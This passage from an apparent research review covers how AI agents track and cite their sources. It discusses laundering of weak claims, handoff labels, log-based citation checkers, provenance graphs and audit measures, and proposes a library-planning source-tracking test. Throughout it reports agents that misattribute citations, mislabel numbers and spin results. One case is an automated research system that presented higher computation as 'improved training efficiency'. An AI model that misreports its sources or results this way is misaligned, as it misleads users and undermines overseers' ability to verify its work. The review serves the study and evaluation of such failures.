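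GPT-5.5 counted the same trial twice in four of five attempts on two further sets. When told to group papers by trial, it stopped making this error and still counted separate trials as independent. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, counted the same trial twice in every attempt even with this instruction.

### Passing on the conclusion

In many agent systems, one model reads the sources and another writes the answer from a summary. Jiao and colleagues tested how this handoff affects judgments about sources. Each of four models read the pages of a weak-origin scenario and wrote a short briefing. Each also recorded the claim, the type of source behind it, whether anything had independently verified it, and the reason for that judgment. The same model then wrote an answer without seeing the pages again. The table shows the results for 100 scenarios.

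| Model | Its own label identified the weak origin | Called established, from its summary alone | Called established, with its own label attached | Called established, with a label from Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 cases as weak, but when it answered from its own prose summary, 76 of its answers called the claim established. When the summary included the label, only 3 answers did so, all in cases that GPT-4o had labelled wrongly.

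Jiao and colleagues' explanation, that the judgment gets lost in the handoff, is incomplete. GPT-4o laundered 72 of the claims in the main test even though it had all the pages, so switching to a summary made little difference. The improvement seems to come from making the model commit to a judgment about the source and then keeping that judgment available as it writes.

With labels from Opus, each of the four models also accepted all 96 control claims, so the labels didn't make them too cautious. A fixed English sentence worked just as well as a structured record. When Opus instead had to explain the evidence in a freely written briefing, this prevented all the laundering, but the models accepted only 344 of the 384 control claims because Opus sometimes added doubts of its own.

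The models followed the labels even when a confident briefing contradicted them. But in Kwon's experiments with stored memories, agents often acted on a confident sentence even though it was tagged as unverified. This may be because Jiao and colleagues told the models to take the record into account and say how well established the claim was, while Kwon's agents had to grant or refuse a request.

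The models also repeated wrong labels. When GPT-4.1-mini assigned the labels, it described 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The four models then called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was correct. A system that relies on labels therefore depends on the accuracy of the model or software that assigns them, and one mistake can affect every later answer.

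The original labels also had no category for one good source that other pages repeat, such as the library's energy report. Jiao and colleagues have since added a count of independent sources to the record. They tested one claim at a time, so it is unclear how well this would work for a report with dozens of claims that share some sources.

### Missing links and an agent's own copies

Every page in LaunderBench lists the pages it cites, but real web pages often copy without saying so. An agent then has to infer the copying from dates, quotations or similar wording, and similar wording can mislead. Bara tried to count sources by grouping reports with similar explanations. The estimated number of sources changed by 1.4 when the style of the explanations changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number went from one to four. Bara chose the styles to make the task hard, so the result shows that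 the method can fail but not how often it would.

Jiao and colleagues also collected twenty real cases of circular reporting, such as the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. They gave the models pages that repeated the claims. GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Claude Opus presented 1, though Opus had an advantage because it recalled some of the hoaxes from training. For ten of the cases, the researchers added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented 7 of the ten as fact, apparently counting the original edit as one more source that agreed.

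The twelve models in the main test date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, laundered none of the 100 weak claims. With the neutral pages, it accepted 18 claims that rested on one entry and 99 that rested on two.

A harder question for long tasks is whether these results apply to an agent's own copies, since all the repeated claims in LaunderBench came from outside. An agent that finds its 10 percent guess in a note and a planning document is reading text in its own style, and usually neither file cites the other. Earlier experiments suggest that this could make the copies either more or less persuasive. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to an answer they can see is theirs, but Chen and colleagues found that models challenge a false claim more readily when it seems to come from outside, as a retrieved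 note does. A direct comparison would give a model the same number of copies of a claim in two conditions, one where the claim began as the model's own guess and one where it came from an outside page.

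## Checking the sources an agent reports against a log

Users mostly learn about an agent's sources from phrases in its answer, such as "according to the energy report". An agent can attach such a phrase to any claim, and the reader usually can't see the documents and tool results the agent used. The harness normally keeps a log of what each tool returned and when, so software or another person can later check the phrase against the log.

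### Three questions about one citation

A check can ask three different things about a citation. Does anything the agent received support the claim? Does the source it names support the claim? And did the agent get the claim from that source? The answers can differ, as they do for these four sentences that the library agent might write:

| What the agent writes | What happened | Any support? | Support in the named source? | Obtained there? |
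|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The energy report gives 84,000 kilowatt-hours" | The agent read this in the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The energy report gives a gas price of 11 cents" | The price-lookup tool returned the price | Yes | No | No |
| "The council newsletter gives 84,000" | The agent read this in the report and found the newsletter later | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The energy report gives 48,000" | The agent misread the report | No | No | Yes |

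The newsletter citation would pass most checks, because the newsletter contains the number. But if the energy company withdrew its report, someone who relied on that citation would leave the figure in the budget.

Comparing texts can answer the first two questions, but the third depends on the order of events. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that updates a report on a user's spending. The report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the assistant retrieved gives $1,832.48, so comparing the two exposes the error. Only the log of the assistant's actions can show whether it consulted the user's Chase account before it reported the total.

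### Why a matching number proves little

The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for the number it reported. Suppose the files contain 5,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, each rounded to three decimal places. There are about 1,000 possible values, so the chance that an invented one matches at least one result is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

With four decimal places, the chance is still about 39 percent. A matching number can also refer to something else. If the energy report lists 11 radiators in the library, searching it for "11" will appear to confirm the gas price.

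*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this kind of check fails. It used a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write papers on fifteen open research problems and handed in all their files. Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave the same value for the quantity the submitted paper described. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were missing altogether.

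After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five untraceable numbers were real values that agents had mislabeled. Agents had reported a standard deviation as a mean, a baseline's score as the new method's, and a single run as an average of several. One paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

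Searching for matching values found every traceable number but rejected few untraceable ones. Its specificity, the share of untraceable numbers it rejected, was 13 percent on submissions the researchers had held back while developing their methods and 5 percent on the others. When they made each number wrong by adding 7 to its last decimal place, 88 percent still matched something.

The stricter checker adds two tests. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in a result file. It then repeats the comparison for ten nearby wrong values, and the paper's number must score higher than all ten. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in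 the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

According to the human labels, 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable, including 27 of the 29 in the held-back submissions. The checker achieved this accuracy by certifying only about 23 percent of all the numbers. Nineteen of the 31 held-back numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

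Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the human labellers, had the opposite weakness to the checker. It recognised about 95 percent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with 7 for the checker. On the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the two together did better than either alone. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

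The checker certified 76 and 63 percent of the numbers from OpenAI's two agents, and between 8 and 17 percent of those from each of the other seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's agents report more traceable numbers, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for OpenAI's agents and for the others. But the sample was designed so that about 40 percent of its numbers were certified, which would push the share found towards a half for almost any agent. Some of the gap in certification rates may therefore come from how clearly each agent labels its result files.

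### The right number for the wrong thing

The same problem occurs with financial filings, where written rules determine what each number means. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked agents 540 questions about 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of only one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

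NumTrace keeps a record for each number an agent reports, with five fields:

- the exact place in the filing where the number appears;
- what the agent says the number refers to (the organisation, quantity, period, unit and scope);
- what the number at that place really refers to;
- whether the agent copied the number or calculated it, and from which inputs;
- the first logged step at which the agent's output disagrees with the reference answer.

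Software then runs three checks and gives a separate verdict on each. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to what the agent says it does. The support check tests whether an authoritative filing backs both the number and what the agent says it refers to. The figure of 256 shares passes the value check but fails the other two.

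| Agent | Passes value check | Passes binding check | Passes value but fails binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

Between 68 and 82 percent of each agent's failing claims passed the value check but failed the binding check. Some of these were correct sums of the wrong inputs, which is a different mistake from mislabelling a copied number. Excluding those sums, the range is 54 to 72 percent. Questions about group holdings were the hardest. Fewer than half of the claims answering them passed the binding check, though only nine groups were available for these questions.

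Comparing the answers with a correct answer would have caught most of these errors but would not have explained them. It would also have missed 37 claims in which the value was right but the description was wrong, usually because the agent gave the wrong period.

An agent can make a binding error without losing track of a source. The agents could make only six searches per question. Zhu and colleagues ran standard queries under the same limit and found all the necessary evidence for just 57 percent of the questions they could score. An agent that never received the rows for the whole group may report the one row it has. The filings are also public, so even a correctly cited number may have come from training.

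The scoring software needed checking too. After the researchers fixed faults in it, Claude's binding score for the same answers rose from 70.8 to 93.8 percent.

### Telling similar sources apart

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the second question, whether the named source supports the claim. In its example, a medical agent writes that a drug reduced deaths "according to the patient's chart". Nothing in the chart supports this, but a clinical trial in the agent's search results does, so a checker that pools all the evidence accepts the claim.

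ProvenanceGuard splits an answer into individual claims and, for each one, finds the source whose text is most similar in meaning. A second model checks whether that source supports the claim. ProvenanceGuard then compares that source with the one the agent named and blocks the answer if any claim fails.

The main test used 361 claims from 40 runs of a medical agent. ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but it also blocked 67 of the 222 it should have allowed. A checker that blocked everything would have caught all 139, so the first figure means little without the second. A checker can also block a claim without finding its true source. ProvenanceGuard found the true source for 86 percent of the 260 claims that had one, with at most two candidates to choose between.

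In a harder test with about ten candidate sources per claim, ProvenanceGuard picked the exact source 50.3 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but its accuracy fell to 39 percent when the candidates included a similar chart or another patient's record. It was still good at blocking unsupported claims in this test, so the blocking score alone would not show that it often picked the wrong source.

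It also caught all 50 citations that the researchers had deliberately swapped. These swaps were easy to catch because each credited a fact from a patient's record to the medical literature, or vice versa. Confusion between two patients' charts would be harder to catch and probably more dangerous.

The method finds the most similar text, so it can't answer the third question. If two documents contain the same fact, the comparison doesn't show which one the agent used.

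Quotations are easier to trace than numbers or short claims, because a long passage is unlikely to match the wrong document. *EVis+* (2026), a system that helps geoscientists explore data and literature, produced 1,338 quoted passages. An automatic check searched for them in the system's collection of papers and counted a passage as found if it was at least 60 percent similar to the original. It found 92.7 percent of the passages, and the system had credited 95.4 percent of those to the right publication. Only 24 percent of the passages were word for word.

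### When a tool misdescribes its own results

All of these checks rely on what the tools returned, and a tool's output can be misleading about what the tool did. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One of its tools could return at most 20 documents. When 4,772 documents matched a search for the year 1920, the tool's output still began "Found 20 document(s)". If an agent told a user that the archive had 20 documents from that year, its answer would be wrong but would match the log.

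Jeffries wrote two descriptions of the same tool results, one that left out such facts and one that stated them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered questions using each description. The table shows how many of 120 answers in each condition made a claim that was false or that the evidence could not support.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Errors with incomplete wording | Errors with clear wording |
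|---|---|---|
| How much of a document the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results existed in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Clearer wording prevented most of the errors in the first three rows. The clear version sometimes also told the model how to handle the result, which may explain some of the improvement.

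The identifier errors hardly changed. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and almost every document number is also the number of an unrelated scan. An agent that confuses the two therefore gets the wrong page and no error message. In the test, the user asked for a scan number, but the tool had returned only a document number. The clear wording labelled it as a document number, but only 7 of 120 answers stated that no scan number was available.

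The models may have ignored the label, or they may have tended to give some answer rather than none. Having the tool return both numbers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that interpreted the labels correctly could then give the right number.

The wording of the tool output also affected which answers automatic verifiers accepted. Three verifiers judged the same 30 false answers about search coverage, totals and estimates. They accepted every answer when they saw the incomplete output and rejected every answer when they saw the clear version. For 10 false answers about identifiers, the clear version reduced the three verifiers' acceptances only from 18 to 14 out of 30 verdicts.

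Even with the missing facts, verifiers accepted many false answers when they were asked the wrong question. Jeffries gave the verifiers 46 false answers that the agents had written, along with extra information that exposed the errors. The verifiers accepted 61 percent of the answers when asked whether the tool output supported each one, but none when asked whether each one was correct.

### Why not let the log remember?

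If the harness can record every source, perhaps the model doesn't need to keep track of any. For many questions, relying on the harness's log is better. When an agent tells the library manager that she approved the €10,200, software can search her messages and find no approval, however sure the agent is. A log also survives compaction, which may erase the model's own record of its sources.

Current tracing tools record prompts, model responses, tool calls, timing and how calls nest inside one another, according to *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026). For the library task, a log like this would show that the agent opened the energy report and that the file reader returned 84,000, both before the final answer.

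Records like these can make checking more accurate. Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier called SAURON that can query both the log and the final state of the files. They tested it on 100 runs of a personal assistant, in which people had judged whether the agent met each of 2,586 requirements. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of real failures a verifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On requirements about how the agent worked, SAURON scored 0.97, while the best existing verifier, which didn't use the log, scored 0.90. In a separate test with planted failures, SAURON also did better than verifiers that had the full log, so how a verifier searches the log matters too.

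A log of calls doesn't show which input shaped a particular sentence. In the library task, the final call to the model includes the manager's request, the energy report, the gas price, the 10 percent guess and the saved note, all as inputs to the whole answer. The log would look the same whether the model calculated the budget afresh from the report or copied it from its note. Knowledge from training doesn't appear in the log as an input, so the log can't show whether the model got a familiar fact from a document or already knew it.

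A tester can check whether an input influenced the model's answer by changing that input and running the same step again. If the tester changes a figure in the report and the budget changes to match, the model probably used the report. But this takes an extra run for each input, and a model's answers can vary between runs for other reasons.

The log may also lack information that the tools never supplied. *Pramana* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, treats a tool's result as a block of content. The protocol has no standard field for the original source, the measurement behind a number or the reasoning that led to it.

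Timing is another limit, because an auditor can read the log after the task, but the agent makes its decisions from the transcript. Suppose the library agent finds its 10 percent guess in a planning document and is about to sign a gas contract. A log entry showing that the figure was a guess will help only if the harness or the agent looks it up before the agent signs. Typed handoffs, which attach a source label to a summary, are one way to give the model that information.

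*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's text against tool records right after each turn. A separate program produces these records, so the agent can't write them itself. In 60 live runs, the software caught 25 of 26 problems but also raised an alarm in 13 of the 34 runs without a problem. Stopping the agent at every alarm would therefore interrupt a lot of sound work.

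### Recording the link between claim and evidence

A provenance graph records connections that a list of calls leaves out. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance describes a graph with two kinds of nodes: the items in a run (such as documents, tool results and claims) and the steps that handled them. Labelled links show, for example, that one item supports or contradicts another, or supplied its content.

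For the library, the graph would link the 84,000 to the energy report and the 10 percent to the model's own reasoning. The 92,400 would link to both figures, and the budget would link to the 92,400 and the gas price. Software could follow these links from a withdrawn report to every figure that depends on it.

The survey distinguishes this full graph from a narrower view of how the evidence bears on each claim. The narrower view leaves out links that show only what caused a step or what came before it. Two quite different runs can produce the same evidence view, so this view is enough to answer the first two questions about a citation but not always the third.

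Yin and colleagues propose giving each important claim its own entry in the record. Suppose an agent credits a new method with a 4.2-point gain in accuracy, but the experiment it cites recorded a smaller gain. The claim's entry would identify the experiment, the value the agent took from it, and the result of a check. A reviewer could then find all the claims that failed their check without reading hundreds of calls. If new evidence contradicted a claim, the old entry would stay in the record alongside the new verdict. The proposal is a design, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the check it outlines for a paper's numbers had not been built or tested.

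The harness can reliably record that a tool returned 84,000, but not that a particular sentence came from that result, so that link has to be made another way. Software can guess it afterwards by comparing texts, but this has the weaknesses that Alfaqeeh and Alvarez found. Alternatively, the model can state the link as it writes, but then the log depends on the model's ability to track its sources, which the log was meant to replace.

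In *TRACER* (2026), the model links each sentence to a source by naming the tool call, copying out the source text and labelling the relationship as quotation, compression or inference. Another model then checks whether the call exists, whether the text came from it, and whether the label fits. Checking a stated link is easier than finding one, but a model that used one source could still cite another that contains the same fact.

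The software can also restrict what the agent writes. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes a simulation system in which every number in a report must carry a reference to the tool result that produced it. The extraction and arithmetic tools require a snippet of evidence and check the value against it, so the agent can't round or calculate a number on its own. A supervisor also lists in advance the results the report must include, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one. This approach suits simulations better than the library task, where a useful budget has to include a guess.

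A genuine citation can end up attached to the wrong claim, so the link between them needs protection as well. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a receipt that ties together the exact words of a claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source, and the steps the agent had taken up to that point. If anyone moves the receipt to another claim or run, the parts no longer match. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap parts between records. When the researchers kept the citation and the log as separate records, a check caught only 18 percent of citations moved to another claim.

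A valid receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues first checked for support with a simple rule that looks for words shared by the claim and the passage, and it accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it. The receipts are also reliable only if the program keeping the log records everything correctly and doesn't falsify entries.

### Measuring how easy a report is to audit

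*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures for research reports written by agents. Provenance coverage measures how many claims are linked to evidence, and provenance soundness measures whether that evidence supports them. Contradiction transparency measures whether the report shows evidence that conflicts with its claims. Audit effort is the work a reader has to do to verify the claims.

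A report with higher coverage can have lower soundness. Suppose one agent writes 100 claims and links 60 of them, and 57 of the links are correct. Its coverage is 60 percent and its soundness is 95 percent. Another agent links all 100 of its claims, but 70 of the links are correct, so its coverage is 100 percent and its soundness is 70 percent. The second agent's reader has to check all 100 links to find the 30 bad ones, even though the report looks better documented. The first agent's reader at least knows which 40 claims have no evidence attached. Rewarding coverage alone would encourage agents to add weak citations.

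A report can also do well on both and still mislead. Rasheed and colleagues describe an automated research system asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its experiments gave higher accuracy but used more computation. The paper it wrote presented this as "improved training efficiency", with the accuracy figures as the main evidence. Those figures could all have been perfectly linked to the log. A measure of contradiction transparency would have to catch the missing discussion of computation, and to do that a checker needs to know the task as well as the source of each number.

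These measures are still a proposal, and most existing tests cover only part of what they would require. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 entries for benchmarks and datasets related to agent provenance and found none that evaluates the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final claims.

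## Designing a source-tracking test for a long task

Separate studies have developed most of the parts needed for a test that traces claims from an agent's sources to its final report.

This test is an illustration, and nobody has run it. An agent spends 30 turns writing next year's plan for a library in an invented town. The plan is a spreadsheet with 48 entries, each holding one fact. Eight facts come from each of six sources: the user, an energy report, a building survey, a price-lookup tool, a second agent and the agent's own estimates. At turn 25 the publisher withdraws the energy report, and the agent has to clear every entry that depends on it.

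| Turns | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–16 | The agent receives 40 facts and makes eight estimates |
| 17 | The harness compacts the transcript |
| 18–24 | The agent fills in the plan and does some unrelated work |
| 25 | The user reports that the publisher has withdrawn the energy report |
| 26–30 | The agent revises the plan |

### Keeping the answer out of sight

The facts have to be invented, as in LaunderBench, so that the model can't have learned them in training. Jiao and colleagues accepted a scenario only after a second model reported no knowledge of the invented person, place or thing. They rejected about 40 percent of first drafts through this and other checks. A more direct check is to ask the tested model for all 40 supplied facts before the task begins and replace any that it gets right.

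The harness logs the true source of each fact as it arrives and keeps the log where the agent can't read it. The tester decides what to supply and what to leave blank, as in the word-pair task by Ranjan and colleagues. To make the agent produce its own estimates, the tester leaves out eight figures, such as the likely attendance at a new reading group, and asks the agent to fill them in.

Estimates usually sound different from facts in a report, so an agent might identify them by style. To rule this out, the tester can take the estimates from one run and present them word for word in another run as figures from the second agent. Each sentence is then the agent's own output in one run and supplied to it in the other.

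Role tags can also reveal a fact's source. The word-pair models identified all their own words while the blank was still in view, and an agent could do equally well by checking which passages have the model's tag. In the library test, the agent therefore saves every fact, including its own estimates, in one notes file and rereads the file with one tool, so that all 48 facts come back as tool results. An agent that wrote down each source can still find it in the file, and should get credit for doing so.

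Compaction should come before the withdrawal. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that reads several files and concludes that one function is making a test fail. If a later check contradicts this, the agent needs the observations behind its conclusion, but a summary may have kept only the conclusion. Running the same task without compaction would show how many errors the summary causes.

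Sometimes neither the summary nor the notes will contain a fact's source. The tester should look for such facts and report them separately, because the best the agent can do is mark their entries as unverified.

### Scoring the withdrawal

A fact counts as dropped if the agent clears its entry or marks it as needing a new source. The entry must have been in the plan at turn 24, because otherwise an agent would get credit for dropping facts it had already lost.

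Zhan and colleagues tested how the instruction for writing memories affects the way models handle claims that users never endorsed. With a minimal instruction, seven models kept only 25 percent of these claims and gave too much authority to 22 percent of the full set. When the researchers required the models to keep the claims, retention rose to 84 percent and the share given too much authority rose to 56 percent. That share fell to 10 percent when the instruction also told the models to record who had made each claim and whether anyone had endorsed it.

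Suppose the library agent drops 6 of the 8 facts from the energy report and 4 of the other 40. Let H be the share of the report's facts that it drops, and F the share of the other facts that it drops. Then H = 6/8 = 0.75 and F = 4/40 = 0.10. With the same formulas as for the word pairs:

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.10) ≈ 0.674 + 1.282 ≈ 1.96

c = −½ [z(0.75) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.30

A positive c here means the agent is biased towards keeping facts. The table compares this agent with one that drops everything and one that drops nothing.

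| Agent | Report's facts dropped | Other facts dropped | Entries handled correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 6 of 8 | 4 of 40 | 42 of 48 (88%) | 1.96 |
| Drops everything | 8 of 8 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 48 (17%) | 0 |
| Drops nothing | 0 of 8 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 48 (83%) | 0 |

A test that counted only the report's facts would give the highest score to the agent that drops everything. Overall accuracy avoids that mistake, but the agent that ignored the withdrawal scores only about four points below the one that mostly handled it well, because 40 of the 48 entries should stay anyway.

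The correction from the word-pair study gives misleading scores for agents that drop everything or nothing, because the two groups of facts differ in size. It turns 0 of 8 into 0.056 and 0 of 40 into 0.012, so the agent that drops nothing would get a d′ of 0.66 and the one that drops everything would get −0.66. A correction proportional to group size avoids this. If the tester adds 1/6 to the count for the eight facts and 5/6 to the count for the forty, and twice those amounts to the respective totals, both shares for the agent that drops nothing become 0.02 and its d′ is 0.

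One run gives only a rough estimate. With eight facts from the report, the 95 percent interval for a d′ of 1.96 is about 0.9 to 3.0, even if the agent decides on each fact independently. Twenty runs, each with new facts, would narrow the interval to about 1.7 to 2.2.

The tester should also check where the four facts the agent wrongly dropped came from, because F is 0.10 regardless of their source. If all four came from the building survey, the agent probably confused the two documents. If they came from four different sources, it may just have been cautious.

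### Facts that should survive

A claim may still have support after one of its sources is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models notice when other evidence remains. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority, and the answer should still be B because B has the highest score. In matched cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

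They tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and three adapted reasoning benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
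| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result because every model got it right before the withdrawal. In the other tasks, some of the errors after the withdrawal come from models that couldn't solve the problem in the first place. In the candidate task, the models gave up an answer that was still correct more than half the time. Some of their written reasoning suggests they did so because they left a candidate out of the comparison after it lost priority.

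The library test could include the same trap with eight facts that appear in both the energy report and the building survey. The agent should keep these entries and cite the survey. An agent that drops them has correctly traced them to the report but forgotten that they also appear in the survey.

The agent should drop claims that it derived from the report, so in the simple version of the test, all eight estimates must depend on other sources. A fuller version would include estimates based on the report and check whether the agent drops those as well.

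*PACMI* (2026) describes a test with 100 cases and 300 questions. Each case has six stored memories and one piece of new evidence. One memory supports a second, and a third uses the second, so the new evidence can undermine all three. The other three are controls: one that is related but still valid, one that only sounds similar, and one that is unrelated. If an agent also discards the controls, it is probably discarding whatever resembles the new evidence instead of following the dependencies. The questions also cover how things stood in the past, which matters because an agent that drops a report's figure from a plan should still be able to say what the report contained.

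### Swapping the sources

The energy report's facts might be easier to trace than the survey's only because they are all about energy. To rule this out, the tester can put the same facts in different sources in different runs. With five outside sources, five versions of the task are enough to put each set of facts in each source once. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which studies how agents choose between items from different websites, used a similar swap. It removed any mention of the original site from each item's text, then showed the item with each of two sources and in both positions.

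*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares claims from users with claims from documents by swapping the source named in the prompt. The researchers gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Some questions came with a claim about the answer, attributed to either the user or a document. Both kinds of claim used the same templates and appeared in the same place in the prompt.

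The main measure is how much a correct claim raises the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o-mini on everyday knowledge, a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by about 12 and one from a document by about 18, a user-to-document ratio of 0.66. The ratio averaged 0.895 over all 54 combinations of model and question set, and the document had more influence in 39 of them. The ratio ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, so the user clearly had more influence on some models.

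This preference almost disappeared with more natural wording. When the claims simply stated an answer, the average ratio was about 0.85. When they were written to suit the question, it was 0.97 for everyday knowledge and 0.99 for mathematics. The preference may therefore not carry over to a long task, where documents contain ordinary prose. The "document" was also just a sentence in the user's message, whereas agents usually get documents through a tool.

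### When the channel changes with the source

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) used a more realistic setup but did not keep this control over the channel. The audit gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, either from an image-analysis tool or in a message quoting a radiologist. The table covers only the cases that the model had answered correctly at first.

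| Model | Cases | Gave up the correct answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the correct answer after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

It looks as though the three newer models trust a human expert much more than a machine. But the radiologist's finding was quoted prose in a user message, and the model received it without asking. The tool's finding was structured data in a tool result, and the model had to request it. Either difference could explain the result, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. To separate them, the researchers would need two further conditions, shown here for Opus 5:

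| Who made the finding | Arrives in a user message | Arrives as a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist | 10 of 13 | Not tested |
| A machine | Not tested | 1 of 13 |

Sonnet 5 appeared more resistant to the tool's false findings than it was, because it called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases and the scoring counted the other 7 as successes. It gave up its answer in 3 of the 8 cases where it saw the false finding, a rate of 38 percent rather than the 20 percent calculated from all 15. A source-tracking test also needs to check that the agent received each fact it is tested on, since it can't lose track of a fact it never saw.

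Other studies disagree on which source has more influence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a tool than from a user. Models also accepted a user's value more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points.

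*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that changing the stated source of a wrong draft made little difference to how often GPT-4o-mini gave up a correct answer. The model received the same draft with different source descriptions on 64 questions it could answer correctly by itself. It gave up 25 to 28 percent of its correct answers whether the draft was attributed to a teammate, an unverified tool or no stated source, compared with 1.6 percent when there was no draft.

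The models, tasks and wording differ so much between these studies that nobody can yet say why the direction changes. For the library test, the practical solution is to send the same source by two routes. The energy report could arrive through the file reader in some runs and as text pasted in by the user in others. If the agent traces the report's facts equally well in both, the channel probably doesn't explain the difference in how well it traces facts from the report and from other sources.

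### Asking about sources in a separate copy

Asking an agent about sources can make it more careful, as happened when Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label weak sources. Roy and colleagues therefore never asked their models whether they had noticed a conflict. In a separate condition, they told the models to check automated findings against the image. With this instruction, Haiku abandoned 50 percent of its correct answers in favor of the tool's, compared with 83 percent without it. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 21 percent, compared with 43 percent. The samples were too small to be sure of the effect.

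Such prompts don't always help. When Park and colleagues told five of their models to review the remaining evidence after a withdrawal, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by only 3.2 points on average.

If the questions about sources come after the withdrawal, the agent can also see which entries it cleared from the plan and infer that they came from the report. A better method is to save the whole state at turn 24 and continue from it several times, as Pakhomov and colleagues did with edited histories. One copy of the agent receives the withdrawal and another receives the questions about sources. A third learns that the publisher has withdrawn a document the agent never used, which shows how many entries the agent drops merely because a withdrawal was mentioned.

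The tester can then compare the agent's answers with its actions, fact by fact:

| Source the agent names for a fact from the report | Drops the fact | Keeps the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The energy report | Knows the source and uses that knowledge | Knows the source but doesn't use it |
| Another source, or none | Drops it for some other reason, perhaps general caution | Has lost or confused the source |

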